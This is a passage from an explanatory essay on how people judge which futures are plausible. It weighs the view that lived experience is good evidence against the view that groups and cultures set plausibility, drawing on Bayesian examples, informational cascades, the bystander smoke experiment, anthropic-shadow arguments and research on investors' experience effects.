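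Locke's questions about witnesses all affect this calculation. The king had found the ambassador sober and fair, which suggests that he would rarely invent the story. If he would do so only 1% of the time, the probability rises to about 49%. With the original figures, the same report from a second independent witness raises it to about 78%, and from a third to about 99%. Three sailors who all heard the story from the ambassador would count as one witness, or not much more, because their reports are not independent.

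It would be a mistake to then subtract something for the forty years in which the ruler has never seen frost. Write F for those forty years. If water hardens in Holland, the chance of a frostless forty years in Siam is close to 100%. If water never hardens anywhere, the chance is also close to 100%. The ratio that Bayes' rule uses is therefore

P(F|H) / P(F|not H) ≈ 1

and F leaves the probability of H where it was. The same forty years are strong evidence on a different question. If Siam's own rivers froze in one winter out of ten, a run of forty winters without frost would have a chance of only about 1.5%.

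Before treating a quiet past as evidence of safety, a person should ask whether the new case comes from the same process as the past ones. The man in the blackout example has lived through forty winters on his city's electricity grid, and that experience is relevant to next winter there if the grid has stayed much the same. Neither he nor the woman who grew up with daily power cuts on a different grid has learned much about the other's city.

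Critics could test the evidence view by having people tell each other what they have seen. If people's judgements differ only because they have seen different things, their judgements should then move closer together, provided they trust each other's reports and agree about which cases are relevant. If two people who meet these conditions share everything they have seen and still disagree, they must differ in something besides what they have seen.

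### How well everyday experience predicts

Some of the best evidence that people learn well from their surroundings comes from *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), by the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum. They asked people questions such as how long a man will live, given his current age, or how much a film will earn in total, given its earnings so far. They then compared the typical answers with predictions calculated from the real distributions of life spans, film earnings and so on.

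The right way to extrapolate depends on the kind of quantity. Suppose that the moment at which you ask is equally likely to fall anywhere in the total, and that your best prediction is the figure that the true total is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Three common shapes of distribution then call for quite different rules:

- Life spans cluster around an average. For a young man the best prediction is close to that average, and for a very old man it is a little above his present age.
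- Film earnings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. The best prediction is a fixed multiple of what the film has earned already.
- The reigns of Egyptian pharaohs follow a curve with a shorter tail. The best prediction is the length of the reign so far plus a fixed number of years.

People's typical answers followed the appropriate pattern for most of the quantities, though nobody had shown them the figures. They even used roughly the right rule for pharaohs, but their predictions were somewhat too long, apparently because they overestimated the average reign. This is what you would expect if people learn the shape of a distribution from the world around them, and do less well where they know of few cases.

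However, the answers that matched so well were medians across many people. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei (2008) showed that a crowd could produce much the same medians if each member remembered only a couple of cases and used a simple rule to predict from them. The match is therefore better evidence about the experience of a group than about any one person's. The questions were also about ordinary things, where remembering a few cases helps a lot. They didn't test how people judge a danger that none of them has faced.

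### Good use of a bad sample

Psychologists who take a sampling approach offer an explanation of how experience can serve people well on some questions and badly on others. In *Beware of Samples!* (2000), Klaus Fiedler argued that people are often quite accurate about the cases they have met, but go wrong because they fail to allow for how they came across those cases.

In one series of experiments, Fiedler and his colleagues let people draw records from a card file about women with and without breast cancer, and asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have the disease. When the cards were sorted by diagnosis, people tended to draw a similar number from each part of the file. Breast cancer is rare, so their sample contained far too many women who had it, and their estimates, which followed the sample, were much too high. They drew sensible enough conclusions from the cards,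 but didn't correct for how they had chosen them.

The tourists Northridge met made a similar mistake about Japan. They did not consider that a cheap group tour does not take its customers to see an army at war.

Peter Juslin and his colleagues describe people as naive intuitive statisticians, who treat the properties of a small sample as if they were the properties of the world. This can make a person overconfident even when nothing has distorted the sample. Suppose that someone has seen n cases of something, drawn at random from a process that does not change. The chance that the next case falls outside the range of those already seen is

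2 / (n + 1)

because the new case is as likely as any other to be the highest or the lowest of the n + 1. With four cases this comes to 40%. A person who has seen four and feels nearly sure that the fifth will lie within their range is overconfident, though he remembers all four perfectly.

The sampling approach supports part of the view that local experience is good evidence. On this approach, people's judgements depend on their surroundings largely because they use the information there, not because they ignore evidence. But people can use that information well and still misjudge, because their surroundings determine which cases they meet, and they can seldom tell from those cases alone how the cases were selected.

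### Starting from what usually happens

Skilled forecasters deliberately use past cases. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes the habits of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They usually start by asking how often the event happened in a reference class of similar cases, then adjust for what is special about the new case. In the book's example, a forecaster judging whether a particular family has a pet should first look up what share of households have one, and only then consider the family's children, house and income.

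To estimate the chance of the three-week blackout, a forecaster might collect fifty years of records from 200 cities with similar grids, or 10,000 city-years. If those records contain 20 blackouts of that length (an invented figure), her starting estimate is 0.2% a year. She would then raise it if the city had neglected its power lines, or lower it if engineers had recently added a second connection. The man's own forty quiet winters are only a small part of the data.

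Forecasters also often give extra weight to the status quo. Most governments survive most months, and most treaties in force today will be in force next week, so a forecast of no change is often hard to beat on short-range questions. For the same reason, it can be reasonable to ask for more evidence from someone who predicts an upheaval than from someone who predicts another ordinary year.

Choosing the class is difficult. The 200 cities could be limited to those with cold winters, or to those whose power companies are the same age. Each choice may give a different rate, and the records alone do not show which is right. To choose well, the forecaster needs some idea of what causes long blackouts. The choice matters little if the classes give similar rates, but if they give 0.2% and 5%, the forecaster should probably report a range and state the causal assumption behind each end.

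### When the process changes

Past cases can mislead when the process that produced them has changed. A river that flooded once in a century may flood far more often after builders pave the land upstream. A resident who relies on the old record will then underestimate the danger, even if he remembers that record accurately.

Defenders of experience can reply that changes have a record too. Suppose that the river's behaviour has shifted four times in 200 years, or about 2% of the time in any one year. The chance of at least one shift in the coming decade is then about 18%. If the yearly chance of a flood is 1% under the old conditions and 5% after a shift, the estimate for the tenth year is

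0.82 × 1% + 0.18 × 5% ≈ 1.7%

This figure is better than 1%, and it still comes from experience. However, it treats every shift as a change for the worse, which a real estimate would not. The method works when similar changes have happened often enough for someone to count them.

The view that local experience is good evidence works much less well for a change with no precedent. The defender's best answer here is Hume's remark about Muscovy, that people cannot reasonably be sure what will happen in circumstances they have never observed. A quiet past therefore doesn't justify dismissing the danger, and people have to rely on testimony and on what they know of causes. This answers the charge that the view is complacent, but it also concedes that experience of the old conditions may be almost no evidence about the new ones.

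Judging whether two cases involve the same process is also harder than it looks. Water obeys the same physical laws in Siam and Holland, but the king of Siam had no experience of low temperatures and did not know that temperature was what mattered. Someone who does not understand a process may be unable to tell whether he has sampled the relevant part of it. Experience therefore helps most when a person already has a fair idea of which circumstances make a difference.

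### Rare and very large losses

Rare disasters cause a different problem, because most people may never experience one. Suppose each shop in a town has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a fire costing £500,000. The expected loss is £1,000 a year. After twenty years, about 96% of shopkeepers will have had no fire, so the average loss in their own records will be zero. Insurance at £900 a year would cost less than the expected loss, but it would look like a waste of money to nearly every shopkeeper who judged by experience.

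The usual defence is that people can pool their records. Over two decades, a thousand shopkeepers accumulate 20,000 shop-years, in which they would expect around 40 fires. Hume makes a similar point in a note on why some people reason better than others. He says that books and conversation greatly widen people's experience once they have learned to trust testimony. On this account, the shopkeeper who refuses insurance errs by relying on too little experience.

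Defenders of the evidence view can also separate what to believe from what to do. If the king were sending an army to besiege a Dutch town behind a wide river, he would need to plan for the possibility that the garrison could walk across the ice in January. Under the evidence view, he can think the story is probably false and still prepare for the 16% chance that it is true.

Pooling works for shop fires because they happen in different shops at different times. But it helps much less if one event could destroy the whole town, or if most of the expected loss comes from a disaster larger than any in the records. Even a long, accurate record may contain no example of such an event. Defenders of local experience then have to add knowledge of causes, such as how much rain the air can hold or how far a fire can spread, and the accuracy of their estimate is limited by that knowledge.

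### Disasters that leave no observers

Some disasters could not appear in anyone's past, because nobody would be left to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this observation selection effect makes people underestimate the danger of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. People can only examine a past that allowed them to exist, and that past may have had fewer such catastrophes than a typical one.

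Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe. Let P be the chance that it happened in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. For people who exist today, the probability that it happened is

P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and his co-authors take P = 0.5 as the chance of a very large eruption in a million years of human evolution, and Q = 0.1 as the chance that humans would survive it. Given that humans did survive, the probability that the eruption happened is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. Treating 9% as the real chance of such an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they conclude that a historical record deserves no confidence at all for an event that would certainly have killed everyone.

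They expect the bias to affect hazards that could have destroyed our species or its predecessors, that remain quite uncertain, and whose frequency people estimate largely from traces on Earth, such as impact craters. Nobody could find the trace of a 100 km object that struck the Earth within the last million years, because nobody would be here to look if such an impact had happened.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes the claim that this biases estimates from the historical record. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an argument on the same side. P affects whether humanity exists only by affecting whether the catastrophe happened, so once you know whether it happened, your existence gives no further evidence about P. The discussion compares this with tossing a biased coin hundreds of times and perhaps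 repainting a tile if it ever lands heads. You only need to count the heads to estimate the coin's bias, because the colour of the tile adds no information.

How strongly a record without catastrophe suggests that the world is safe depends largely on whether people may count their own survival as evidence. In a dangerous world, the probability of catastrophe might be 50%, and in a safe one 1%. The chance that no catastrophe happens and people survive to read the record is then 50% in the dangerous world and 99% in the safe one, so the record favours the safe world by about 2 to 1. If people instead take their survival for granted and ask only how often survivors would find such a record, the figures are about 91% and 99.9%, assuming a 10% chance of surviving a catastrophe. The record then favours the safe world by only about 1.1 to 1. If nobody could survive a catastrophe, survivors in either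 world would always find such a record, so it would favour neither.

The coin argument is right that survival adds nothing once the record is known, but someone who takes survival for granted will object that a coin-tosser sees the results whatever colour the tile is. Philosophers have not settled which treatment is correct, and the choice matters greatly for very long records. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, it would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. This is powerful evidence of safety from natural extinction if we count survival as evidence, but far weaker if we take survival for granted.

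Evidence that does not depend on survival can avoid much of the dispute, as Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge. Astronomers know enough about nearby stars to show that a passing star is very unlikely to pull the Earth out of its orbit, and people now learn more about the danger from asteroids by searching with telescopes than by counting old craters. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, written after fears that a particle collider might destroy the planet, also rejects reassurance from survival alone and instead uses the fact that the Earth formed rather late in the history of the universe. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, observers would be more likely to find themselves on planets that had formed early. The paper uses this reasoning to derive an upper limit of about one such catastrophe in a billion years.

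Most judgements about the future do not raise this problem, because events such as floods and blackouts leave plenty of witnesses, though not always nearby. Even on the most favourable reading, humanity's long survival offers reassurance only about dangers that were present during those 200,000 years, and no comparable reassurance about a danger that people have only just created.

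## The view that groups and cultures settle what counts as plausible

If the Dutch ambassador in Locke's story had stayed in Siam and raised children there, they would have heard about ice from a father they trusted, and so had better evidence for it than the king. But they would never have heard of ice outside the home, whether in conversation, shops or proverbs, and any friend they told would have laughed. On the evidence view, they should go on believing their father, because nothing that happens in Siam is evidence about how water behaves in Holland. A sociologist might still expect the belief to fade, or to survive only as a family joke.

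On the group view, other people supply reports and also affect which reports a person hears, which seem worth checking and which are embarrassing to repeat. Scholars have developed several versions of this idea, which differ a lot in how much they claim.

### The social base of a belief

In *The Sacred Canopy* (1967), a book on the sociology of religion, Peter Berger argued that a worldview stays real to people only as long as certain social processes keep renewing it. Each new generation must grow up with it, and adults must keep acting together as though it were true. Berger called this social base a *plausibility structure*, and he thought secular worldviews need one as much as religious ones do.

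Berger's main example is Peru before the Spanish conquest. The religious world of the Incas was self-evident to the people who lived in it because everything they did together confirmed it. When Pizarro killed the ruler Atahualpa, he removed that society's main support. Berger says the world based on that society then began to disintegrate very quickly, even though nobody had refuted any of its beliefs.

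Berger thought the same thing happens to individuals. A captured Crusader who has to live among Muslims loses the company that made Christianity seem obvious. A convert who wants to stay converted has to drop the people who kept his old religion credible and spend his time with people who share the new one. Berger says Jews whose social lives lay entirely inside a ghetto were much less likely to convert than Jews in the open societies of the modern West.

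Berger is describing beliefs that people never question, because everyone they know behaves as if they were obviously true. This goes well beyond copying, since someone who copies a neighbour usually knows that there was a choice. He also thought that elaborate arguments for a belief tend to appear when its social base is under threat. Medieval Christian and Muslim thinkers, for example, each had to explain the other side away, and they used much the same intellectual tools to do it. Berger was writing about religion, not forecasts, but the idea also applies to everyday expectations, such as the assumption that the lights will work tomorrow, which nobody feels a need to defend.

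Berger denied that ideas merely reflect the society around them. Once people have worked out a set of ideas, it can change how they live, and he remarks that intellectuals sometimes come up with very strange ideas that later have important effects. Nancy Ammerman (2018) explains in *From Canopies to Conversations* that a religion's plausibility structure consists of the relationships and social settings that support its doctrines. First-time readers often assume instead that a religion loses this structure when its doctrines start to look illogical.

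Ammerman also thinks that Berger got something wrong. He pictured each believer inside one all-covering structure, which could be as large as a society or as small as a sect. Most people in modern societies move between settings with different assumptions, and mix them freely, like the patient who prays for God to guide the doctor's hand. She puts the weight on conversation instead. In her research on everyday religion, people who attended services often told the most spiritual stories about their lives, but it mattered more whether they also joined in things like choir practice, committees and study groups, where people chat. (This is only an association. People who already see their lives in spiritual terms presumably join more of these groups.)

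Her version seems more useful for judgements about the future. A grid engineer can have colleagues who routinely discuss long blackouts and neighbours who have never mentioned them. The engineer then has two plausibility structures for the same event, and which one guides her judgement may depend on whether she is writing a maintenance plan or deciding whether to buy a generator.

### Visions held by institutions, and plausibility as something people negotiate

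Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim (2009) applied similar thinking to governments. In *Containing the Atom*, they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea and introduced the term *sociotechnical imaginary*. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, summarise it as a collectively held vision of a desirable future that institutions stabilise and that motivates and legitimises joint action. In Jasanoff and Kim's account, the American state presented itself as a responsible regulator that kept a dangerous technology contained, while the South Korean state presented nuclear power as a means of national development.

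An imaginary differs from a popular opinion because it has budgets, laws and training programmes behind it. An official who privately doubts the nuclear future still has to staff the reactor programme, and every reactor she helps to build makes that future easier to believe in and more likely. It is harder to say how much of the difference between the two countries comes from their visions. South Korea had little fuel of its own and fast-growing demand for electricity, while the United States had plenty of coal and gas, so the two governments might have chosen differently even with the same vision.

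In the nanotechnology project that Selin describes, the organisers wrote short scenes about imagined products, and scientists checked them for technical plausibility before the public discussed them. Such a check can catch a device that breaks a physical law, but a chemist has no special authority on whether anyone would build, buy or allow the device.

Sergio Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, argues that plausibility depends on both the scenario and the people who judge it, in their particular circumstances. If he is right, a team that throws out every scenario it considers implausible is also protecting its own assumptions from challenge. Nele Fischer and Sascha Dannenberg (2021), in *The social construction of futures*, turn this idea into a research method. They propose studying why a future makes sense to a group to find out what the group takes for granted about the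 present. That method would work even if the more ambitious claims about plausibility were false.

A culture may supply images of the future more than judgements about which futures are plausible. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering, about futures with AI and robots. They asked the students what they could imagine and, separately, what they expected to happen. The students easily imagined bad futures. Many mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and about a third of the sample named a film instead of describing the future they had in mind. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and abstract, such as better healthcare and more security. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so these images had evidently reached students who did not seek them out.

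But the students did not usually treat the films as forecasts, though they thought milder versions of the problems in them could be real. The study also had no comparison group from a place without Hollywood films, so it can't rule out the simpler explanation that disasters are easier to describe than improvements wherever you grow up.

### A room full of smoke

Bibb Latané and John Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) is the classic experiment on how agreement forms from one minute to the next, which these accounts barely cover. Male students at Columbia University, who thought they had come for an interview about city life, were filling in a questionnaire when smoke started to come through a vent in the wall. The experimenters waited up to six minutes for somebody to report the smoke, which by then made it hard to see.

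| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student and two of the experimenters' helpers, who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students, none of them helpers | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If three students in a room had each acted as they would have alone, the chance that at least one of them reported the smoke would have been

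1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

The actual figure was 38%. These are small samples, but the gaps are too large for chance to be a good explanation.

People might keep quiet in a group for reasons unrelated to plausibility. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an entry in a teaching resource on psychology studies, separates two explanations that Latané and Darley gave for people's failure to help. With diffusion of responsibility, each person thinks somebody else will deal with it. With social inhibition, people are unsure what is happening and hold back because the others are doing nothing. The group changes what a person thinks is going on only in the case of social inhibition.

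The interviews afterwards support the social inhibition explanation. Students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire but steam, vapour from the air conditioning, or smog that the experimenters had pumped in to imitate a city. Two thought it was a truth gas. Some may have made up these explanations to excuse having sat still. A student trying to work out what the smoke means keeps a calm face, and the student beside him takes this as a sign that there is no danger, although the first student is also unsure.

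### How sensible people can agree on a wrong answer

In the smoke study, people misread each other. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that a group can go wrong even if nobody misreads anything. In their model, people choose one after another, and each person has some private evidence and can see everyone's earlier choices. An *informational cascade* starts when it becomes rational for a person to follow the earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests.

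Suppose several engineers must each declare publicly, in turn, whether a three-week blackout is plausible. There is a right answer, both answers start out equally likely, and each engineer's private evidence points to the right one two times in three. Each engineer hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. An engineer who finds the evidence evenly balanced overall goes with her own private evidence.

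The first engineer announces the verdict his evidence suggests, so the second can work out what he saw. If her evidence agrees with his, she gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence balance and she goes with her own. Others can therefore infer from the first two verdicts what each engineer privately saw.

Now suppose that the first two engineers both said "implausible", and that the third engineer's evidence suggests the opposite. Her evidence cancels one of their two pieces, which leaves one in favour of "implausible", so that answer is right with a probability of 2/3. She therefore says "implausible" and keeps her evidence to herself. The fourth engineer knows that she would have said this whatever her evidence, so he learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice she did, as does everyone after him.

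The first two engineers are both right with probability (2/3)² = 4/9, and both wrong with probability (1/3)² = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next two start afresh. The chance that the line eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

A cascade usually starts quickly. After ten engineers, the chance that none has started is (4/9)⁵, or about 2%. In the original paper, people who find the evidence balanced toss a coin, which makes the second verdict less informative. With evidence of the same quality, the paper's formula then gives a two in seven chance of a wrong cascade.

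An error rate of one in five is better than each engineer would manage alone, since private evidence misleads one time in three, so following the others makes sense for each of them. But the group wastes much of its evidence. If 101 engineers had pooled what they saw and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. A newcomer who hears a thousand engineers agree, and knows how they came to agree, should be only 80% confident, however certain he feels, because only two of the verdicts gave him any information.

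This also makes such agreement fragile. The evidence behind a cascade amounts to odds of 4 to 1. If an engineer has evidence against the consensus that is right nine times in ten, her odds are 9 to 1, so she should contradict everyone before her, and others may then follow her. Bikhchandani and colleagues think this helps explain why customs can collapse so fast. Americans found it scandalous for unmarried couples to live together in the 1950s but hardly noticed by the 1980s. If people had conformed only because they feared punishment, or liked conforming, a small shock would not normally have changed their behaviour.

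Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) tested the model in a laboratory, giving participants evidence that was right two times in three. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they could have. But people do not copy as readily as the model assumes. Georg Weizsäcker (2010) combined 13 such experiments and found that participants typically went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded about 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds would have justified doing so. This reluctance makes individuals wrong more often, but it helps those who choose later, because they see more independent judgements.

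The model differs most from ordinary life in that real colleagues can ask each other for reasons. When people share their evidence as well as their verdicts, contrary evidence accumulates, and enough of it will eventually change opinion. The model therefore describes views about the future better when people hear only the verdict ("nobody serious worries about that"), which probably happens quite often.

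### The cost of an odd forecast

The engineers in the example want only to be right, but real forecasters also have reputations to protect. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a related model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which a manager may imitate the manager before him to look able. John Maynard Keynes made this point in 1936, writing that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

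This problem is worse for unfamiliar risks. Suppose a perfectly calibrated analyst thinks a three-week blackout has a 10% chance of happening next winter. If she warns everybody, nine times out of ten nothing will happen and she will look foolish. If she keeps quiet and the blackout comes, she will be wrong along with everyone else, which will do her little harm. Now suppose 30 out of 100 engineers privately take the blackout seriously, but only three of them say so. A newcomer will hear three warnings and may well treat the silence of the other 97 as evidence against a blackout.

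Ridicule can discourage people from speaking. Luke Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, notes that journalists use "Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, as shorthand for the threat from advanced AI, but also to mock people whom they accuse of falling for science fiction. Such mockery portrays people who warn about AI as gullible without offering an argument against their claims.

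Forecasters sometimes make their own scenarios harder to take seriously. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that ends in one version with human extinction and in another with people settling the solar system. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation published by the magazine Reboot, the AI researcher Saffron Huang says she thought its later parts were too much like science fiction to convince readers new to the subject. Her interviewer disagreed and suspected that such readers might find the story compelling, but neither of them had data on this.

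### Different forecasts from the same trend

If culture affects judgements of the future, people from different cultures should sometimes make different predictions from the same information. The best-known evidence that they do comes from five studies in *Culture, Change, and Prediction* (Ji, Nisbett and Su, 2001). Chinese participants expected more change from an initial state than American participants did. When something was already rising or falling, such as a growth rate on a graph, they were also more likely to expect the trend to change direction, while the Americans more often expected it to continue.

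The researchers connect this with old intellectual traditions. On their account, most ancient Greeks assumed that a change under way would continue in the same direction, while Chinese thinkers put more emphasis on cycles, in which things turn into their opposites. In one of the studies, Chinese participants were also more likely than Americans to consider people who predicted change wise. Predicting a reversal may therefore help a forecaster's reputation more in China than in the United States.

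Either habit can be reasonable, because which one predicts better depends on the kind of series. A growth rate that has been unusually high for two years often falls back, while a village that has been losing its young people for thirty years usually keeps losing them. We also can't tell from the studies where the difference comes from. On the group view, it comes from shared ideas about how the world works. A defender of the evidence view could reply that many Chinese people in 2001 had lived through far more upheaval than most Americans, and had learned from it.

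*Cultural Sharing in a Global Village* (2009) fits the group view better. It reports that European Americans predicted change less often than East Asians did, but predicted more of it after seeing East Asian places or the yin-yang symbol, including when they forecast share prices and the weather. The effect was stronger in people who knew the symbols well or had spent longer overseas. If this is right, people can pick up a culture's beliefs about change, and use them when reminded of them, without having lived through the history behind them. But other researchers have failed to reproduce many effects of this kind, where a brief cue changes a later judgement, so it would be unwise to rely on this result.

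Upbringing affects young children's judgements too. Corriveau, Chen and Harris (2015), in *Judgments About Fact and Fiction by Children From Religious and Nonreligious Backgrounds*, told 5- and 6-year-olds several kinds of story and asked whether the main character was a real person. When the story contained only ordinary events, all the children said yes. When it contained a miracle by God, children who went to church or a religious school said the character was real, while secular children said he was made up. Secular children were also more likely to call the character fictional in fantastical stories, in which something impossible happened by magic or for no stated reason.

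Religious and non-religious children judged the ordinary stories alike, so some news sites went too far in reporting that religious children struggle to tell fact from fiction. In their review of research on children, Goulding and colleagues also describe a narrower effect, in which the two groups differed only when the strange event resembled one in scripture.

The result fits the group view, since the children differed in what the people around them treated as true, and presumably none of them had seen a miracle. But it fits the evidence view almost as well. As Corriveau explained in HuffPost, the team was interested in how children learn about things beyond their first-hand experience, and a 5-year-old has little choice but to trust adults. A child whose parents, teachers and priest all say that Moses parted the sea has their testimony as evidence, and she has no way to know that they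 all depend on the same book and so are not independent witnesses.

### What a social circle knows

Other people can improve our predictions, although this report has so far treated them mostly as a source of error. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Mirta Galesic and colleagues (2018) studied the 2016 presidential election in the United States and the 2017 one in France. They asked people how they would vote, as pollsters normally do, but also how their acquaintances would vote. The answers about acquaintances improved predictions of national results, results in individual American states and individual people's votes. They also helped to explain why some people changed their minds at the last minute.

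This could work because, if 1,000 people can each say how ten acquaintances will vote, the pollster learns something about up to 10,000 voters, including some who would never answer a survey. The real gain is smaller, because circles overlap and people guess wrong. A person's circle can also influence her vote as well as inform her about the election. The last-minute changes suggest that this happened, since people may drift towards the candidate their friends support.

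This method suits elections unusually well because the result is made up of how people's acquaintances vote, so every social circle contains a small part of the answer. That is not the case for an unfamiliar risk, such as a three-week blackout. Ten friends who have never seen one have no separate pieces of information about the grid. Asking a thousand such circles would measure very precisely what people believe without making the chance of a blackout any less uncertain.

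### Could a whole group be wrong?

In its strong form, the group view holds that calling a future plausible means only that the relevant group takes it seriously. A group then couldn't be wrong about which futures are plausible, just as French speakers as a whole couldn't be wrong about which French words are rude. Few writers say this outright. Berger doesn't, since an account of what keeps a belief credible leaves open whether the belief is true. But writers who describe futures as "socially constructed" often come close to saying it.

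One problem with this view is that it makes dissent self-contradictory. If an engineer said of a possible blackout, "we all dismiss this, and we shouldn't", her colleagues would understand her. But if the group's judgement settled what was plausible, she would be contradicting herself, much like someone who said that a word was polite although every speaker found it rude. Her colleagues may even come to agree with her, and if they do, they will say that they used to be wrong, not that the blackout became plausible when they changed their minds.

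Berger's leading example also counts against the strong version. Inca society sustained a complete and stable picture of the world, but whatever the Incas agreed about their future, it did not stop outsiders with horses and steel from conquering them. Similarly, three of Latané and Darley's students could agree that the smoke was harmless, but that would not have made them safe if the building had been on fire.

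The strong version is more convincing for futures that depend on what people expect. If enough depositors think that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Huang gives the example of venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts money, which helps the technology win the market. She argues that a prominent forecast about AI can also help bring about what it describes, and that forecasters underrate this influence. That seems right for some things, such as how much companies invest. It is much less convincing for whether a particular design works, because investors' confidence in a bridge does not affect whether it can carry its load. Even where expectations matter, a group can misjudge its influence. Many investors have been sure of a technology, put money into it and lost everything they invested.

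Defenders of the group view have a better reply. Anyone who calls a group wrong has to use some standard, such as a choice of reference class or a view about which witnesses are reliable, and people learn those standards from other groups. So before the event, the critic's community and the group disagree, and no neutral party can decide between them. This is largely true, and it is a good reason for critics to be modest. But it concerns who can know the answer in advance. Whether the river floods doesn't depend on either group, or on which one's hydrologists had the better method.

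People can partly check a group's verdict before the event by asking whether the group would have reached it if the facts had been different. In a cascade, the tenth engineer would have said "implausible" whatever her own inspection of the grid had shown, so her verdict is no evidence about the grid. Nor is the silence of a member who keeps quiet to protect her reputation. But if several engineers had inspected different parts of the grid and written down their conclusions before they met, their agreement would be strong evidence, even to someone outside their profession who found the conclusion strange.

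## Whether lived experience moves expectations too far

The check on a group's judgement also applies to one person's. If two people with access to the same public records forecast the same national figure, and their forecasts differ only because one of them grew up in a bad decade or lives in a town where house prices are rising, at least one of them is not making the best use of those records.

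Economists have found many such differences and call them experience effects. In *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise*, Malmendier (2021) defines them as differences between how people respond to an outcome they lived through and how people respond when they are fully informed about it but did not live through it. On her reading of the research, people act as if what they experienced is more likely to happen again than it is, even when they know the real odds. A defender of the evidence view can accept this pattern but question whether people are fully informed, because few know the whole record. Someone who has only her own forty years to go on may be reasoning well from too little evidence.

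### Stock returns over a lifetime

In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 to test whether stock market returns over each respondent's lifetime predicted what the household did with its money, after allowing for age, the year and household characteristics. People who had lived through low returns were less likely to own shares and more pessimistic about future returns. Those who did own shares put less of their liquid wealth into them.

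A plain average would treat a crash last year and a crash forty years ago alike, so the researchers let the data decide how fast old years fade. In their formula, the return from k years ago gets the weight

(age − k)^λ / Σ (age − j)^λ

where the sum runs over the years of the person's life, from last year (j = 1) back to the earliest (j = age − 1). If λ is 0, every year counts equally. A positive λ gives recent years more weight, and a negative one favours childhood. The surveys pointed to a positive value.

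With λ = 1, the weight on last year is 2 divided by the person's age, which is 6.7% at age 30 and 3.3% at age 60. Suppose shares usually gain 7% a year but lost 40% last year (both figures are invented). The crash lowers the thirty-year-old's average by about 3 points and the sixty-year-old's by half that. A crash twenty years ago has nearly the same weight for both, about 2.3%, and a crash before a person's birth has none.

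Whether these weights are mistaken depends on what other information people could have used. An investor who had a century of returns and thought the market worked much as it always had would give each year a weight of 1%. She might favour recent years because she thought the market had changed, but if that makes returns from the 1930s a poor guide, it does so for investors of any age. Favouring recent years is therefore fairly easy to defend, but weights that depend on date of birth make sense only if people do not know, or do not use, what happened before their time.

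Two details suggest that hard times changed people's expectations rather than, for instance, making them poorer or more timid in general. People were pessimistic in what they said about future returns as well as in how they invested, and households that had seen low bond returns avoided bonds in particular. Malmendier and Hamilton (2024), in *New Lessons from Behavioral Economics*, add that only 13% of those who were teenagers or young adults during the Great Depression later invested in the stock market. That figure is less striking than it sounds, since few Americans of any generation owned shares in the mid-twentieth century.

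None of this shows that the pessimists were wrong about returns. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, come closer to testing this, using six sources of data on investors' expectations between 1963 and 2011. Investors expected high returns when past returns had been high, which was when economists' models implied low returns ahead. If the models are right, investors were too optimistic at those times. However, the study tracks the average investor's expectations over time and doesn't compare people with different pasts.

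### National forecasts from local house prices

House prices allow a cleaner test, because people in the same country at the same time can see very different local price changes. In Arizona, prices rose by up to 30% in 2005 and fell by more than 25% in 2008, while in Indiana they changed by less than 1% a year on average. Kuchler and Zafar (2019), in *Personal Experiences and Expectations about Aggregate Outcomes*, used a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, with 8,104 respondents between December 2012 and April 2017. Respondents estimated how much US house prices would change nationwide over the next year, and the researchers matched each answer with past prices where the respondent lived.

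For each extra percentage point that prices in their ZIP code had risen in the previous year, people expected national prices to rise by an extra 0.1 points. For prices in their state, the effect was 0.2 points. If prices had risen ten points more in one person's state than in another's, the first person would expect about two points more national growth, when the average forecast was 5.5%. Experience also affected how sure people were. Those from places where prices had varied widely gave a wider range for the national figure than those from places where prices had been stable.

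Respondents were all forecasting the same national number, so if they had known all the public figures and used them well, their own town's prices would have had no special influence. Growth in Phoenix would have had the same weight in a forecast made in Phoenix as in one made in Indianapolis. Respondents failed this test, which is not very surprising, and Kuchler and Zafar's second test is more forgiving. If people rely on local prices because they know no others, they should rely on them more where those prices have been a better guide to national prices, but the respondents did not do this.

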